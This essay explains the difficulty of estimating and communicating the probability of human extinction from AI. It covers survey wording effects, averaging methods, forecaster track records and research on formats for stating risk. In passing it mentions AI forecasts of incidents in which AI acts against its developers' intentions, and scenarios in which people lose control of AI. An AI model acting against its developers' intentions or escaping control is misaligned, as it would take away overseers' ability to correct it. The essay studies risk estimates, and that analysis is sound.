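Surveys that let people give any probability often get a surprisingly large number of 50% answers. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded that many people who give this answer use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know", and don't think the event is as likely as not.

Such answers can greatly raise an average without affecting the median. Suppose 80 people put the chance of extinction at 2% and another 20 say 50% because they have no idea. The median is 2%, but the mean is

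(80 × 2% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 11.6%.

This is one reason to be careful with the mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median was 5%. Some researchers do believe that disaster is about as likely as not, and their answers of 50% look the same as those from people who answer 50% because they don't know.

Answer bands can cause a similar problem. The Harvard audience's median before the talk was in the 40–60% band. Few of the audience were very confident then, so some may have chosen this middle band because they were unsure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the use of bands among several possible reasons why the audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'.

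Listing reference events with their odds might reduce the number of 50% answers, because a person who sees a coin flip listed at 1 in 2 may notice that 50% is a strong claim about extinction.

### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the answer format and the examples separately, and give each version to different people. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested having some people answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as lightning (0.0003%), and others answer in 1-in-N form after seeing only fairly common ones, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car crash (1 in 100 over a lifetime). A third group could answer in 1-in-N form with no examples.

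The table shows how the median for extinction should compare with the original 5% under each explanation.

| Explanation | Percentages, rare examples | 1-in-N form, common examples | 1-in-N form, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare examples pull estimates down | far lower | similar | similar |
| Percentages push estimates up | similar | far lower | far lower |
| People choose a number that sounds very unlikely | near the rarest example | near 1 in 100 | hard to predict |

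The experiment could also vary the rarest example, showing one group 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a billion. If people are choosing whatever number sounds very unlikely, the second group should give lower estimates. People with a firm belief about the chance of extinction should give roughly the same estimate in either group.

Another test would avoid numbers by asking whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a random newborn becoming president. Anyone who says extinction is more likely, but puts its chance at 1 in 15 million, has given inconsistent answers.

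None of this would show whether the examples make people more accurate. To test that, researchers need to ask about events whose probability they can check. Karger suggests starting with deaths from lightning or falling fridges, then moving on to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now. Past data still help with that question, but technology could change the answer. If one way of asking worked best at each stage, researchers would have some reason to use it for extinction, although data on lightning can't show that it works there too.

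Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but that the team had data from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. The team doesn't appear to have published the results yet.

### Are experts affected too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the examples to affect both groups less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

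Even a smaller effect could greatly lower the estimates. Another commenter imagined the new question lowering the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, figures that few people would find alarming.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites the 750,000-fold drop to criticize how the institute words questions for its regular panel of AI experts. The drop is a good reason to test the panel's questions, but it doesn't show that experts would react as strongly to the wording as the public did.

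The best evidence on experts comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. As in the 2022 survey, most respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI.

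| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

In 2023, as in the 2022 survey that Harris and Raskin quoted, the narrower question about losing control had a higher median than the broader one. Noise could have explained the reversal in 2022, but the 2023 groups were several times larger, and a difference as large as the one between their means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The bias towards more specific stories is now the more plausible explanation.

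Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference. The researchers may expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

The question with five outcomes produced by far the lowest mean, although it should arguably have produced the highest. People answering it had to assume that the powerful AI would exist, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction. One likely reason is that the answers had to total 100%, so giving more to extremely bad outcomes left less for the other four. A question about extinction alone doesn't make people consider the alternatives.

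Wording had a larger effect on the researchers' predictions of when AI would reach certain milestones. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. The predictions also depended on whether people were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% or for the chance for particular years. For AI that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

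Wording can therefore affect AI researchers' estimates too, but none of these changes resembled the institute's second survey. All the extinction questions asked for percentages, and none came with a list of rare events. Grace and colleagues accept that such a list might lower their respondents' estimates. They doubt that the drop would be as large as in the institute's survey, partly because researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This evidence is indirect, because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it.

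AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace still described the results as "coming soon". Nobody can say how much AI researchers' 5% estimate depends on their having answered in percentages until someone asks them the 1-in-N question with examples.

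## Is a number useful when the chance cannot be measured?

Even if nobody can measure the chance, putting a number on it can help people see how far they disagree and decide what to do, though it can't show that any of them is right. Critics say a percentage makes people forget this limit, and some think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI.

### The case against the estimates

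Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. One way is to point to similar past cases, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it.

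A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them judge how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable theory predicts how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave.

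That leaves personal judgement. People might trust a forecaster with a good record, but nobody would believe someone who was good at calling elections if they announced that aliens would land within a year. It is also hard to detect people who overestimate rare events using ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better. Under another common scoring rule, it would take around a trillion.

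That example exaggerates the difficulty, because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high, since correct estimates would produce that result only 5% of the time. The events in such a test would still be very different from extinction.

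Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would owe an explanation to the companies that lost out.

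Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many hunches produces only a "single baseless number". In Shendruk's view, people believe the figure because of the reputation of the expert who gives it, and it distracts them from harm AI already does, such as helping scammers.

Harford asks what the estimates are for. People often make predictions to start a conversation, get attention or build a reputation, and even an accurate prediction may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't think about which machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know the correct p(doom) without knowing how AI might kill people or which law would prevent it.

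A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that policymakers need to know how much a measure would lower the risk. For an asteroid, they can compare the risk if nobody acts with the risk if someone tries to deflect it. AI has no clear baseline for this comparison, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

### What the numbers are good for

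Describing a chance only in words can hide a disagreement. In the 2023 exercise on AI, the worried group and the sceptics gave estimates of existential catastrophe that were far apart, yet both could have called it "unlikely".

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers solve this problem, because people interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan's optimistic estimate of 15%, for example, bewildered experts. In their view, experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a blunt statement in words, even one they disagree with.

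Decisions also imply something about the probability, even when nobody states one. Suppose a measure would certainly remove the risk of extinction and cost $1,000 per person. If a government values a statistical life at $10 million, the measure is worth buying when the risk is above 1 in 10,000, and refusing it means acting as if the risk were lower. Real measures might fail, so a refusal could also mean that the government doubts the measure would work.

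Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another commenter asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help "even if the risk is negligible". The commenter replies that the policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

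Finally, other people can check a number and argue with it. Adrian Kent could criticise the limits on the collider risk only because physicists had published them. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that planners can use them alongside scenarios. Such tracking works for AI progress, where the outcomes are known within a few years, but not for extinction.

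### A coin you haven't inspected

Comparing an estimate to coin flips can make it seem more solid than it is. We know that the chance of four heads in a row from a fair coin is 6.25% because we know how the coin behaves, and nothing we learn before the first flip will change it. A 5% estimate of extinction risk is similar in size, but new evidence about AI could move it to 0.5% or 20%.

Not knowing a coin's bias can also change the probabilities you calculate. If you consider every possible bias equally likely, the chance of heads on the first flip is still 50%, but the chance of four heads in a row is 20%, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is biased towards heads.

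Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) uses a six-sided die to separate randomness from ignorance. The roll is random, but you have also seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. The true chance could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if they all do. Lohn calls the lower figure "Belief" and the higher one "Plausibility", and shows that the same probability can hide very different amounts of ignorance.

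| Case | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| AI catastrophe, well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe, mostly ignorant expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

The probability is the evidence for the event divided by all the evidence, for and against. Both experts would give a p(doom) of 25%, but the second means that almost anything could happen. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

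Those answers would be guesses too, as Lohn accepts, and combining them is harder than combining probabilities. In one example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining percentages represent ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if they represent evidence against a catastrophe. A government still has to decide whether to act, and a range from 0.1% to 99.7% does little to help it decide.

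### Averaging 10% and 0.1%

Suppose one model of the danger from AI gives a 10% chance of extinction and another gives 0.1%. If you think the two models are equally likely to be right, the probability to act on is

(½ × 10%) + (½ × 0.1%) = 5.05%.

Two bags of 1,000 balls illustrate why. One has 100 red balls and the other has one. If you choose a bag by flipping a coin, your chance of drawing a red ball is 101 in 2,000, or 5.05%. Expected deaths are 830 million under the first model and 8.3 million under the second. Their average is 419 million, which is also 5.05% of everyone alive.

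The lower estimate hardly affects the result. If the second model gave one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 5%. The result depends mainly on how much credence (degree of belief) you give the more alarming model.

| Credence in the 10% model | Credence in the 0.1% model | Probability to act on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.05% |
| 25% | 75% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.2% |

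Nobody can measure these credences either, so the average is only as good as the judgement behind them. But the calculation shows that someone who thinks the alarming model is probably wrong may still have to take the risk seriously. It also shows the value of research, because a study that identified the right model would tell you whether the risk was twice your 5% or a fiftieth of it.

A geometric average gives a much lower answer. For two estimates, you multiply them and take the square root:

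√(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1%.

If people convert their estimates into heads in a row and average those numbers, they are using a geometric average, perhaps without realising it. A 10% chance is equivalent to about 3.3 heads in a row and a 0.1% chance to about 10.0. The average, about 6.6 heads, is equivalent to a 1% chance. Forecasters usually take the geometric average of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 1.04% here.

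*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, defends the ordinary average for cases where one of several models is roughly right but you don't know which. It also shows that the geometric average of odds can be inconsistent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Every outcome should get one-third, but the geometric method gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. You could scale the answers so they total 100%, but then your estimate for one outcome would depend on whether you had also asked about the others.

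Several commenters on the post prefer the geometric method. One imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Others point out that the geometric method has been more accurate than the ordinary average on Metaculus questions.

The choice of averaging method can decide whether an estimate sounds alarming. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric method to reach a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%. Bates argues that any average misleads when the uncertainty is so wide, and prefers to show the whole range, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

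The geometric average has a good record of combining forecasts on questions with known answers, where a very low estimate may reflect strong evidence. But someone who must act without knowing which of two models is right faces the same problem as the person with the two bags, and should use the ordinary average.

Neither method is right when experts have independent evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Together, their evidence should lower the estimate to 10%. AI experts have often read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between experts with independent evidence.

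### Checking the forecasters

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved.

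| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters were too cautious about some technologies and too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's,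 which is some evidence against Shendruk's view of averages, at least for questions where people have relevant information.

People who did well on these questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than people who did badly. This check therefore can't show whether the experts or the superforecasters gave the better estimate of extinction risk from AI.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Alexander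 (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among their failures. One such surprise could be bad luck, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but a long series of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck.

These errors are a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on AI progressing slowly. They don't test the rest of the argument, because a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI, or whether it would then kill everyone.

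### AI forecasters and smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters every week. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation. At the launch in September 2026, the dashboard used the median of four models. These are their forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

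| Deadline | AI models | Panel of human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford's lower figure may reflect a later update.

The models also forecast harm that people could survive and measure, including cyberattacks, epidemics caused by humans and incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage, because we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. The institute can also examine how the risk depends on AI progress. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months than it had forecast, the chance it gave of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

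In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is some reason to take the models seriously. But according to Alexander, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as human ones have. AI models also did significantly worse on "if this, then that" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. And like the language models that Kauk surveyed, they may be repeating published human estimates.

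Smaller disasters may be of little help in estimating the risk of extinction. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to reveal a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

### Extreme losses

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) object to any use of forecasting tournaments for extreme events. Their paper, *The Probability Conflation*, is a reply to Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who had argued that experts' probabilities can provide information about such events.

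A tournament typically asks for the chance that a loss will exceed some threshold *K*. Taleb and colleagues point out that the expected loss from such events has two parts:

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫<sub>*K*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *P*(*x*) d*x*,

where *P*(*x*) is the chance that the loss is greater than *x*. The first part is the threshold multiplied by the chance of passing it. The second accounts for how far beyond the threshold the loss might go. For wars and pandemics, where a few huge events cause most of the deaths, the second part can be far larger than the first. Someone who is good at forecasting whether a loss will pass the threshold may know nothing about the second part.

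The same mathematics shows why it is hard to learn about huge disasters from smaller ones. In a common model of extreme losses, the chance of a loss greater than *x*, *P*(*x*), is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>, so a smaller α makes huge losses more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills more than 100,000 people. The chance that it kills more than 830 million, a tenth of humanity, is 1 in 83,000 if α is 1, but about 1 in 900 if α is 0.5. Researchers would need a long record of deadly AI disasters to choose between these values.

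The objection about the size of the loss is weaker for extinction itself. Extinction kills everyone, so if we count only people alive today, the loss is fixed and the probability is the main unknown. The objection is stronger for forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. A 5% chance of that could mean anything from 42 million expected deaths, if it kills exactly a tenth, to 415 million, if it kills everyone.

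Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the estimated chance of a war in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. It might not, but estimates of extinction risk differ by much more than that, and a government could reasonably respond differently to 10% than to 0.1%.

They propose instead studying the whole range of possible losses and what makes some of them so large. Damage that multiplies, as an infection does, is more likely to become extreme than damage that adds up. This approach doesn't give a probability of extinction from AI either, but it suggests asking whether an AI failure could spread before anyone stopped it.

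## Which way of stating the chance is best understood?

A whole-number percentage is the safest way to state a chance of a few percent. A 5% chance tends to feel larger when written as "1 in 20", and people interpret a word such as "unlikely" as very different numbers. Nearly all the evidence comes from medical research on how to describe the chances of diseases and side effects, so applying it to extinction takes some judgment.

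The largest collection of this research is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which produced 1,119 findings from 316 papers (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*). Its reviews grade the evidence on each format and distinguish several meanings of "understood", such as whether people remember a number, whether they can tell which of two chances is larger, how large a chance seems and how much it worries them. Because a format can do well on one of these and badly on another, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) decline to name a best format in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*.

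### Percentages and "5 out of 100"

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), which asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient called Mr. Jones. Some read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence after leaving the hospital. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues) reports that 21% of the first group refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of the second.

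The two groups seem to have pictured different things. Peters (2020), in *Affect and Deliberation*, lists thoughts that people wrote when the chance was 10%. Those who saw the percentage wrote comments such as "Very few people are violent", while those who saw "1 out of 10" wrote "He could be the 1 out of 10" and "Some guy going crazy and killing people".

In a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, *Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) found that "20 out of 100" made only those who worked in forensic facilities more cautious. A vivid description of the violence also made only that group more cautious.

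Among the public, the difference may be small or absent. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found five good comparisons of percentages with rates such as "10 in 100". None showed a significant difference in how likely the event seemed, and they call this strong evidence. But none of the five measured worry, which frightening images should affect most. The review also left out studies of professionals, so it doesn't contradict the result for Mr. Jones.

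The project's search ended in 2020, and two other studies did find a difference. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, percentages made the risk seem lowest, "x out of 100" made it seem higher, and "x out of 1,000" made it seem higher still. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people who read frequencies thought side effects were more likely than people who read percentages did, in three of four scenarios. The question isn't settled, but neither format is clearly easier to remember, and most readers will probably react similarly to 5% and "5 out of 100".

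Extinction gives a separate reason to prefer the percentage. In medicine, "5 out of 100" can refer to a hundred patients, but for extinction it means five out of a hundred possible futures. Someone reading quickly could take it to mean that five people in every hundred will die. The opposite argument applies in medicine, where *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticizes "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it leaves out which group of people the 10% describes. Extinction has no such group, and a phrase that suggests one makes a degree of belief look like a count of people.

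### Large numerators

People often pay more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the population. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, asked people to rate how risky 11 causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when it "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", although the second rate is nearly twice the first. The other causes and a second experiment showed similar results.

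The same thing can happen with time periods. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) asked 48 Australian students to rate cancer and ten other causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25. The students did this twice, a week apart, once with daily figures (cancer kills 100 people every day) and once with yearly figures (cancer kills 36,500 people every year). The average rating was 13.2 for the daily figures and 14.5 for the yearly ones, though 18 of the 48 students rated the daily figures higher. The paper also describes a Spanish study of medical treatments that found a much larger effect. People would accept a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when they read deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they read deaths per 1,000.

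Later results are less consistent. Ancker and colleagues describe five other comparisons of rates with different denominators, and only one showed a difference in how likely the event seemed. Large numerators can still mislead some readers, and a figure such as 415 million expected deaths may alarm people partly because it looks large.

### "1 in 20"

There is stronger evidence that the 1-in-N form makes a chance feel larger. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues first reported this in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, based on seven experiments that compared forms such as "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000".

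*Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014) reports five attempts to repeat the result, three of which found no significant effect. The paper then combines data from these attempts and the original experiments, covering 1,131 people in total, and still finds an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. This means a typical person who read the 1-in-N form gave a higher rating than about 66% of those who read the other form, compared with 50% if the form made no difference.

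*1-in-X bias* reports five more experiments with 975 adults, who judged their risk of catching a disease from figures such as "1 in 12" or "3 in 36". Judgments differed between the two forms by only 0.18 standard deviations, which brings the 66% down to about 57%. These experiments also compared people's judgments with the stated chance. People overestimated it in both forms, but by more with the "1 in 12" form, which also made them slightly more willing to cancel a trip to avoid the disease.

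Ancker and colleagues settle most of the disagreement between individual studies. They count 16 findings in which the 1-in-N form made a chance seem larger or more worrying and six in which it had no effect, and they rate the evidence as strong. The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people judged the same increase in immigration, and 54.1% of those who read it as a percentage called it high or very high, compared with 76.5% of those who read it as 1 in N.

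The form may have the opposite effect when people give their own estimates, as in the second survey of college graduates, who also saw a list of rare events. Slovic and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast with frequencies. Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates than those who answered in probabilities, but they considered a patient more dangerous at any given level of risk.

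The 1-in-N form may also make two chances harder to compare, because a larger N means a smaller chance. For example, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that "1 in 100" and "1 in 250" may be harder to rank than "10 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000". The evidence is weak. Two good studies found that people did better with a shared denominator, one found no overall difference, and another found that people did as well with the 1-in-N form as with rates, and better than with percentages.

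A shared denominator has no drawback, however, and it helps with calculations. Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change become 100 in 1,000, 33 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. Readers can then easily see that the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics and a hundred times the risk from climate change.

### "Unlikely"

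*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies of the numbers people attach to phrases.

| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Somewhat unlikely | 31% |
| Fairly unlikely | 25% |
| Quite unlikely | 24.5% |
| Rather unlikely | 22.5% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very unlikely | 12% |

The typical listener takes every phrase in the table to mean a chance well above 5%. If a speaker calls a 5% risk of extinction "very unlikely", the typical listener may think the risk is more than 10%. "Quite unlikely" also sounds more likely than "unlikely".

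The average meanings people give to common probability phrases are fairly stable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists "unlikely" and "very unlikely" among five expressions that people interpret similarly enough across studies to use in a standard scale. But individuals vary widely around those averages. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) asked 881 people about 29 Dutch phrases and found large differences, among statisticians as well as everyone else. Decades earlier, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found the same problem when 23 intelligence officers read phrases from their own reports. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes Kent's survey and adds that translation can also change the meaning. German accountants read the probability phrases in international accounting standards as lower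 chances than American accountants did.

Some organizations try to solve this by defining the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very unlikely" for any chance up to 10%. That range includes both a 5% chance of extinction and Ord's one-in-a-million estimate for asteroids, but not the 12% that people take the phrase to mean on average. The European Commission, in its scale for the side effects of medicines, uses "common" for a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which also includes 5%.

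Readers don't reliably adopt such definitions. Ancker and colleagues cite 12 findings in which the European Commission's words made side effects seem more likely or more worrying than the matching numbers did. In *Words or numbers?* (2014), Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from ten randomized trials. The effect may not hold for every word, since comparisons of other terms with numbers gave mixed results.

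Psychologists have also found that people can read the same word as a higher chance when the outcome is severe. This effect is hard to isolate because severe events are usually rarer, which should lead people to read the word as a lower chance. If the effect applies to extinction, people could take "unlikely" to mean even more than 20%.

People seem to understand a chance better when it is stated in both words and numbers. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read both, and the gap was widest for low chances. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication* reports that numbers can also increase trust, though many people find them difficult. Words are still useful for explaining what the number represents, such as one person's guess.

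### Pictures of 100 figures

An icon array shows a chance as a grid of small figures with some shaded, such as five out of 100 for 5%. In several comparisons, a chance seemed smaller when shown as an icon array than when given in numbers, though other comparisons found no difference. Adding an array to a chance already written as "5 in 100" doesn't change how large the chance seems or how much it worries people. Adding one to a chance written as "1 in N" can make the chance seem smaller, which offsets some of the exaggeration caused by that format.

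The unshaded figures are essential. Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that people think a chance is larger when they see only the affected figures, such as a row of five with the other 95 left out. Grouping the shaded figures also helps, because people find grids harder to compare when those figures are scattered.

People remember the chance better when the icons look like people than when they are plain blocks. For extinction, though, five shaded people out of 100 would look like a disaster that kills 5% of humanity, not a 5% chance that everyone dies. Each icon should instead stand for a possible future, perhaps drawn as a small globe. No experiment appears to have tested this.

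There is little evidence so far that animated or interactive graphics help people understand a chance. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) looked at several kinds, including simulations of chance events. In one good study, people remembered a chance better from a still grid than from a spinner they could turn themselves. An on-screen coin that keeps flipping until it lands heads four times in a row would need its own test.

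### Ladders and micromorts

A risk ladder shows a chance on a line or column next to more familiar risks. Most ladders that cover rare events use a logarithmic scale, as David Ritchie's Improbability Scale does. In five findings, people who saw a chance on a horizontal scale of this kind thought it larger or more worrying than did people who read it as 1 in N. This effect is considerable because the 1-in-N form already makes chances seem large.

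The cause could be the scale or the other risks shown on it. Ancker and colleagues find moderate evidence that mentioning other risks in a message, such as the chance of a car accident, doesn't change how large the main chance seems, which suggests that the scale is the cause. On a logarithmic line, 1% is only two steps below certainty, so it may look closer to certain than it is. However, one experiment showed people the same comparison risks either on such a line or as 1-in-N figures, and found no difference in how likely the main event seemed.

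A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the daily risk from accidents and violence in Britain. Micromorts make small risks easy to add and compare because they turn awkward decimals into whole numbers. They suit extinction less well, because a 5% chance of extinction is 50,000 micromorts for each person alive at the time, equal to about 137 years of risk at one micromort a day. That is a large number in an unfamiliar unit, and it measures only the danger to one person. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews don't list micromorts among the formats they compare, so it hasn't been shown that people understand them better than other formats.

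### Chances below 1%

Much less is known about how people understand the smallest estimates, such as LeCun's figure of under 0.01% for AI.

The study of COVID-19 risks tested percentages and frequencies down to 1 in 10,000, and risks still seemed largest when stated as 1 in N. It tested no smaller chances, so it can't show how people read 1 in 15 million. The experiment on side effects included chances of 0.1% and 0.01%, but people could answer only in whole percentages, so their answers can't show whether they understood such small figures.

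Icon grids become too large as the chance gets smaller. A chance of 0.1% needs 1,000 icons, and one in a million needs a million. Larger grids may also affect how much people worry. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues describe, grids with more icons increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones.

Describing a small chance as one event every so many years can have the opposite effect. In another experiment, people felt less threatened by a 1-in-N chance when they also read that it meant one case every 3,500 years. "Once every 1,950 years" would be a poor way to describe a 5% extinction risk over a century, because it makes extinction sound remote and repeatable.

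### A 5% estimate restated

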